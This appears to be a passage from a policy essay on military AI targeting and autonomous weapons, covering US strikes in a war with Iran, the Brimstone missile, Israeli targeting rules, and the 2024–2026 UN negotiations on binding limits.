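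The immediate effect may be that people do less work before they approve a strike. If software finds a vehicle, assigns a second sensor to it, matches it to a list and recommends a weapon, the approving officer receives a nearly complete plan. The officer has the same legal authority as before, but nobody has had to form an independent opinion before that point. The pressure to cut delays is explicit elsewhere in US policy, in President Trump's order to rewrite Directive 3000.09 and in the waiver that lets weapons skip senior review in urgent cases.

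### AI in the war with Iran

US forces attacked more than 2,000 targets in the first days of the war with Iran, including 1,000 within 24 hours, an average of one every 86 seconds, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said under oath that AI had helped the military fire more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 separate targets in four days. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the statement is authentic.

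According to Just Security, Stanley's declaration concerned Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that had contributed to work in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software for targeting. Anthropic's chatbot Claude was added to Maven in late 2024. Commanders can use Maven and Claude together to generate lists of targets by type, such as radar stations, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

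AI therefore helped to process targets on a large scale. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, as saying that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". No public evidence contradicts this, but none shows how long a person spent on each target. The 86-second average doesn't measure that time, because many people worked at once and staff had probably prepared some of the targets months before the war.

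*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI. They were warning about the process, and their testimony did not prove that AI had caused a particular strike. An early test of Maven gives good reason for the worry. Just Security notes that the software correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and that its accuracy was only 30 per cent in snow. Maven has improved since then, so these figures do not describe the version used in Iran.

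Militaries also have reasons to want the software. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that in an exercise several years ago, an Army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. Joseph Votel, who led Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his staff often left information unused because they had too few analysts. Some of that information might have shown civilians near a target. Whether AI protects civilians depends partly on whether a staff uses the time it saves to examine each target more closely or to attack more targets.

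Much of the public argument concerns a strike on a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Marijan reports in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that the strike killed at least 157 people, most of them students. Many commentators connect it with AI, but nobody has publicly attributed it to an AI error. In July, Just Security cited reports that commanders had bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, and noted that the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation.

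If those reports are right, the failure was similar to relying on an out-of-date authorisation. A rule blocking any attack based on information older than a set age might have stopped the strike, whether a person or a program had proposed the target. But someone had apparently pointed out that the intelligence was old, and commanders with the power to go ahead still did, so they could probably have overridden the rule as well.

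A supplier also tried to set limits and failed. Just Security reports that in February 2026, Anthropic objected when the Pentagon rejected safeguards the company had proposed for its contract. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. A company can refuse to sell a system without the limits it wants, but its refusal restrains a government only if no rival will supply something similar.

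### How Brimstone got an operator

British forces did the opposite with the Brimstone missile. Planners conceived it in the Cold War to stop columns of Soviet tanks, and it entered service on Tornado jets in 2005. A small radar in its nose scans the ground ahead and compares the echoes with stored patterns of armoured vehicles. The crew could set a search area and fire several missiles at once without seeing or choosing individual tanks. A missile that found no match in the area would destroy itself. Brimstone's limits on area and target class were therefore much like those of the hypothetical drone, although it flew for well under two minutes instead of half an hour.

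These limits suited an invasion by thousands of tanks, but not the wars Britain was fighting. In Afghanistan, the targets were often a few fighters, a pickup truck or a motorbike, with civilians and friendly troops nearby. The missile could not distinguish a fighter's pickup from a farmer's by its radar pattern. The British rules of engagement required someone to positively identify each target, so crews could hardly use the missile there in its original form.

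The Ministry of Defence bought a modified missile under an urgent procurement scheme instead of asking for looser rules, and the first ones were ready in 2008. The new missile, Dual Mode Brimstone, kept the radar but added a sensor that follows laser light. The crew, or a soldier on the ground, points a laser at one chosen vehicle and the missile flies to the reflected spot. If a child runs into the road, the person holding the laser can often move the spot to empty ground, and the missile will follow it. A missile averaging 400 metres a second takes 20 seconds to reach a target eight kilometres away. The laser gives control during that flight, which is when Khan found that many civilians had walked into American strikes.

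The change shows that urgent military need does not always loosen a limit. Here, it produced a weapon that gave people more control and was also more useful. British crews went on to use it widely in Afghanistan and Libya.

But Britain did not give up the original mode of attack. In September 2011, Tornado crews reportedly fired more than 20 of the older, radar-only missiles in one salvo at a group of Libyan armoured vehicles in the desert near Sebha. Someone had evidently judged that there were few civilian vehicles nearby that the missiles might hit by mistake. The Royal Air Force had no general objection to missiles that pick individual targets inside an area. It did not use that mode in Afghanistan because the missile could not meet the rule on identifying targets there.

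### Why limits held or gave way

The cases differ in how much it cost commanders to keep the limit.

| Case | What changed | What keeping the old limit would have cost |
|---|---|---|
| Israel in Gaza | Up to 20 civilians at risk per strike | Many attacks on low-ranking militants |
| US strikes on Islamic State | More officers could approve | Slower support for allied ground forces |
| Drones in Ukraine | Software guides the final approach | Most drones lost to jamming or missed |
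| Brimstone | A person chose each target | Little, once the missile had a laser sensor |

Brimstone's crews lost almost nothing by using laser guidance instead of the radar mode, because Afghanistan had no tank columns for the radar mode to attack and the laser let them hit vehicles that the radar could not have told apart. In Gaza, by contrast, a low maximum for civilian deaths would have ruled out strikes on many militants at home with their families, and the military did not want to accept that. Armies also keep a pilot in control of drones where a fibre-optic cable makes it easy to do so. Engineers who want a limit to last may therefore achieve more by reducing the military disadvantage of keeping it than by making it hard to change.

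The difficulty of changing a limit still affected how quickly it changed. Israel could raise its maximum by order within hours, whereas a new seeker or a spool of cable takes months to design and build. But this delay does not favour tighter limits in particular, since armies in Ukraine went through the same engineering to remove the pilot from the final approach.

It also mattered who suffered from mistakes. In Afghanistan, British soldiers were often close to the target, and civilian deaths damaged a campaign that depended on local support. After 7 October, Israeli commanders were under intense pressure to destroy Hamas quickly, and the people at risk from a higher limit were Palestinians. Israel partly tightened the rules that November, when foreign criticism of the looser rules had begun to harm Israel as well.

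Four cases are too few to establish a general rule. Britain faced no serious jamming in Afghanistan and no threat to its own territory, so it made the Brimstone decision under far less pressure than Israel or Ukraine faced. The cases are also skewed towards limits that armies loosened, because those are the ones journalists investigate. A commander who refuses to raise a limit or an officer who turns down a strike seldom leaves a public record, so limits may hold more often than these cases suggest.

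## Proposals to make the limits international law

When Israel raised its limit on civilian risk in October 2023, it didn't need any other government's agreement. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want to make such limits binding between governments, so that loosening them would break international law. Diplomats have discussed the idea in Geneva since 2014, under the same UN convention that contains the 1996 rules on self-destructing mines.

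### Limits on the weapon, its surroundings and its supervision

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2020 report by Boulanin, Davison and colleagues for SIPRI and the ICRC, sorts possible limits into three groups. Controls on the weapon restrict its targets, its effects, and the time and area in which it operates, and include ways to deactivate it. Controls on the environment keep civilians away from the weapon or confine it to places where there are none. Controls through human supervision let a person watch the weapon and intervene.

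The firing rule for the hypothetical drone consists almost entirely of controls on the weapon. The army could add a control on the environment by warning civilians to leave the box. If nine in ten of the 2,000 other vehicles left, the classifier with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would wrongly flag about two vehicles instead of 20. The share of its flags that were wrong would fall from about half to a tenth, with no change to the software. But some people can't leave or never hear the warning, and the law still protects those who stay.

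The groups of controls also fail for different reasons. Jamming can cut off supervision but does not stop a timer. A column of refugees can enter an area that was empty at launch, and then only a supervisor or a well-chosen firing condition would help. Boulanin and colleagues therefore recommended combining controls to suit the situation.

### Two bans and a set of restrictions

In May 2021 the ICRC proposed binding rules based on this approach. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that apply force against people. For all others, it would limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of use. It would also restrict where armies use them, for example to places without civilians, and require effective supervision with a way to intervene in time.

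The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes wording for the second ban. The ban would cover weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" and weapons whose target profile represents people. The quoted wording closely follows the legal definition of an anti-personnel mine. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire them.

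The proposal to restrict targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, would put armies at a greater disadvantage. A pickup that carries rockets is military only because of how fighters use it, so autonomous weapons could not attack it. An army that expected to face such weapons could move its supplies in ordinary lorries, which would put civilian drivers at greater risk from other kinds of attack. The ICRC replies that a vehicle's use can change between launch and impact, and that a sensor may not detect the change.

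The effect of the ban on unpredictable weapons depends on what users must be able to predict. The commander of the hypothetical drone can predict that about half its flags in the busy box will be wrong, but not which vehicles it will attack. The drone's effects are predictable on average but still unacceptable, so the ban protects civilians only in combination with the other limits.

### What the Geneva draft contained

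A group of government experts worked on a text from 2024 to 2026. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, recorded on 4 September 2026 how members should understand the final definition. Under that understanding, a weapon that chooses its own targets from a class is autonomous even if people defined the class, but the case is different when the attackers have picked out a formation themselves.

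That is close to the American distinction between a target class and a specific target group. But the US directive refers to what a weapon "is intended to" engage, while In den Bosch said only its capabilities matter. A missile able to pick tanks from a class would therefore seem to fall under the UN definition even if its crew always meant to fire it at a chosen formation.

The December draft included most of the limits that make up an envelope. Under it, states "should" make sure that users can anticipate and control a weapon's effects, including by limiting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements". Other clauses called for a defined perimeter, and for timely deactivation or a self-destruct mechanism. Several of these provisions met difficulties in 2026.

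| Provision in the December 2025 draft | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| No use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | The adopted report does not include this ban |
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Israel and Canada said they were not obligations |
| Limit on the number of engagements | A later draft left it out, and Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC asked for it back |
| Military objects only | The July draft left it out |
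| No significant change to mission parameters without a person | The adopted report does not require human authorisation, according to Norway |

None of the provisions on area, time or number included a figure, whereas the mine protocol specifies periods of 30 and 120 days. A cap on engagements would also need to define whether it applies to each weapon or to each decision to launch. If a commander launches 50 drones and each may attack twice, a single decision authorises up to 100 attacks.

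### Requirements or examples

The group spent much of its last session, which began on 31 August, debating whether states would have to apply the limits. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine transcript of one meeting, records Israel calling them practical tools and "merely a list of potential examples". Canada also denied that they were existing or cumulative obligations. Pakistan replied that states should not be able to choose from them as if from a menu. The ICRC argued that the limits were already so general that making them optional would leave them meaningless.

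The ICRC has the stronger argument about the draft. A rule that requires every mission to have some limit on time and area, but lets the commander decide how long and how large, would rule out very few weapons. Israel's objection would be stronger against a rule that set fixed limits, because a time limit suited to a drone over a town could be far too short for a ship defending itself at sea.

The delegates also disagreed about human control after launch. Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgment throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this seemed to imply constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy and be impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway instead took the proposal to mean that if the law requires a new judgment because circumstances have changed, people must be able to apply that judgment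 to the weapon.

Norway's reading would affect loitering munitions much more than air defence. A ship's gun fires for seconds with its crew beside it, but a loitering munition such as the Harpy can search for hours, and a commander who learns that refugees have arrived in the area needs some way to stop it. A weapon that stops unless its operator regularly renews its permission to attack would meet Norway's test even under jamming. A nine-hour timer would not, because the commander couldn't use it to stop the weapon early.

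States also disagreed about weapons that change their own mission. Israel opposed requiring a person to carry out or authorise such changes, arguing that software can make lawful adjustments within limits that people have already set. Türkiye made a similar point on the last day. This objection is easy to answer, because a drone's software could let it change its route, speed and search pattern but not its area, deadline, target class, number of attacks or firing conditions.

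### What the experts adopted

In the final days the chair removed or softened further provisions to get agreement. Under one of these, states would have agreed not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. In den Bosch explained in another United Nations transcript that some delegations rejected "shall" because it is treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties states already had.

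Le Poidevin reported in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) that opposition from the United States and Russia left diplomats doubtful of a deal even on the last day. The group still adopted its report by consensus that night. The report includes the definition and statements that using these weapons lawfully requires "control and human judgment" and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine.

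A week later, delegates listed what was missing from the report at a meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Brazil regretted the loss of references to reliability, predictability and traceability. Ireland was disappointed that the report no longer called for legal reviews of weapons after modification. The ICRC said the report restated general principles instead of giving developers and users specific guidance.

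Ukraine supported keeping requirements for predictability and reliability in the text, along with tests in realistic simulations. Its delegate told the experts that any responsible user would want these qualities, according to a United Nations transcript. Few countries have stronger reasons to want effective drones quickly, so Ukraine's support is some evidence that such requirements need not be a serious burden in war.

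### Where governments stand

By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), the main international campaign for a treaty. They included 66 of the convention's 128 parties. Austria wants common rules because separate national interpretations could undermine the law. New Zealand argues that a binding agreement would create shared standards and last longer.

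Russia opposes new restrictions. It told the September meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons that use AI, that it saw no convincing case for adding to that law, and that each state should decide how people control its weapons. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. Russia has little credibility on this point because it has used drones against Ukrainian cities, but that does not make the argument wrong.

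The United States also holds that existing law is enough, as ThePrint reported in March 2026. In a March 2018 working paper, it argued that autonomous functions could make attacks more precise and reduce civilian casualties, and that governments should encourage such innovation instead of stigmatising it. Suppose a treaty capped search missions at 30 minutes because classifiers wrongly flagged one civilian vehicle in 1,000. If a later classifier wrongly flagged only one in 100,000, a drone could check 100 times as many vehicles with the same expected number of errors, but the treaty would still limit its missions to 30 minutes.

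This is a real drawback of fixed numbers, but the Geneva draft contained none, and a better classifier would still be useful within its limits. The argument also depends on error rates measured in tests holding in battle, which the recognition tests described earlier give good reason to doubt. Better recognition also does not stop an authorisation from going out of date. A treaty could allow for technical progress by letting its members revise the numbers at regular meetings.

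At the September meeting, the United States praised the adopted definition and the work on human judgment. It wanted more time to explain how existing rules apply, through specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. These would be useful whether or not a treaty follows, but governments could stop sharing their practice because the exchanges would be voluntary.

Israel likewise considers existing law sufficient. It argues that people can exercise judgment by designing the weapon, setting its operating limits and planning the mission, without supervising the weapon continuously. This account describes pre-delegation accurately but leaves open how narrow the operating limits must be.

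China's position is less clear. In September it supported the "continuous development of rules" under the convention and asked for a next step that everyone could accept. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it described as lethal, free of human control throughout their operation, impossible to stop, indiscriminate and able to evolve by learning. If the ban covers only weapons with all five features, a weapon with a stop button or a fixed program would not be banned. China could then support the ban without giving up the Harpy or most other weapons discussed so far.

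India wants the discussions to continue under the convention and opposes parallel sets of rules elsewhere. It told the September meeting that countries face different security conditions and that rules should not stigmatise new technology or hold back legitimate research. It also suggested that governments report on how they are applying the agreed principles. Such reports would at least let others compare what each government means by human control.

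### Would a treaty last longer than a policy?

The strongest practical argument for a treaty is that a government can change its own national policy whenever it wants. The Pentagon can rewrite Directive 3000.09 without a vote in Congress. Leaving the UN convention or one of its protocols takes a year's notice, and a country at war when the year ends remains bound until the war is over. A government may most want to drop a limit in the first hours of a conflict, but under these rules it could not legally do so then.

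Governments do leave treaties when they feel threatened. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, mainly because of the danger from Russia. But they had to announce it publicly and wait six months, which gave other governments and their own citizens time to object. Outsiders had no such chance when Israel changed its rules in 2023.

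A government can also stay in a treaty and break it, or interpret vague words to suit itself. A duty to set "appropriate" limits would give a commander nearly as much freedom as the US directive does. A treaty's added value therefore depends on how specific its limits are, and the Geneva experts reached agreement mainly by making their limits less specific.

### What an inspector cannot see

Even specific limits are hard to check, because a drone's area, deadline and target class are set in a file that the army can replace after an inspection.

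Inspecting the software would not by itself show that a state was keeping to the limits, because inspectors would also need to know that every drone carried the version they had examined. Governments also have good reason to refuse inspection, since an enemy who knew a classifier's threshold or training images could build better decoys. Türkiye asked the experts to record that nothing in their report should require states to share source code or training data.

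Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud, the physicist who objected to calling some homing missiles semi-autonomous, proposed in 2013 that each weapon system keep a detailed record of every engagement, including its sensor data and what its operators saw. The state would keep the record secret but give a treaty body a cryptographic fingerprint of it, a short code calculated from the whole record. If anyone later changed the record, it would no longer produce the same code. If an attack was disputed, the state would open the record to inspectors, who would check that the codes matched.

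The method could also protect the envelope from later changes. An army would calculate a fingerprint of each mission file before launch and deposit it with the treaty body. If the drone then struck a vehicle outside its box, the army could not pass off a file with a larger box as the original. The army would have to reveal the limits only if an attack came under investigation.

Inspectors could also open a random sample of records. If one in every 100 showed a breach, opening 100 would give them a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and opening 300 would raise that to 95 per cent. They would learn nothing from the sample about engagements the army had never recorded. A matching fingerprint shows that nobody has altered a record since its deposit, but a record that was false when deposited would also match. Loitering munitions destroy themselves on impact, so they would have to transmit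 their records first, which jamming could prevent.

Drafts from the summer of 2026 required traceability, which was a step towards such records. Britain said the term usually means being able to reconstruct the data and decision logic behind an AI system's output, and suggested relying on the related idea of explainability instead. The adopted report does not include traceability. The December draft had also directed states to set up effective "internal" mechanisms for investigating and reporting possible violations, so each military would have investigated itself.

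A treaty can still have some effect without inspections. A 1995 protocol to the same convention bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, and although it has no inspectors, such lasers have not become standard weapons. But armies gave up little by accepting that ban, because they had other ways to disable an enemy. Where jamming is heavy, they would give up much more by accepting limits on autonomous weapons, and a government that suspected its enemy of cheating would be under pressure to cheat as well.

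### The decision of 21 November 2026

The convention's parties met in November to decide what to do next. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this. According to ABC News, advocacy groups complained mainly of obstruction by Russia, which, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop such weapons.

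Early on 21 November the parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. According to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), this gives them two years to suggest rules, which could be either legally binding or optional. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but accepted that others could take a more pessimistic view. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down.

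The decision extends the earlier discussions and gives the parties a deadline for producing rules. But they decide by consensus, so any one of the 128 parties can block a binding text in 2028, just as a few governments weakened the experts' report in September.

Countries that want a treaty could write one elsewhere, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned in September that moving them outside the convention could deepen divisions. Singapore doubted that a treaty would be effective without the states with significant capabilities in these weapons. The mine ban gives some support to both sides. Its members have destroyed tens of millions of stockpiled mines, but the United States, Russia and China never joined.
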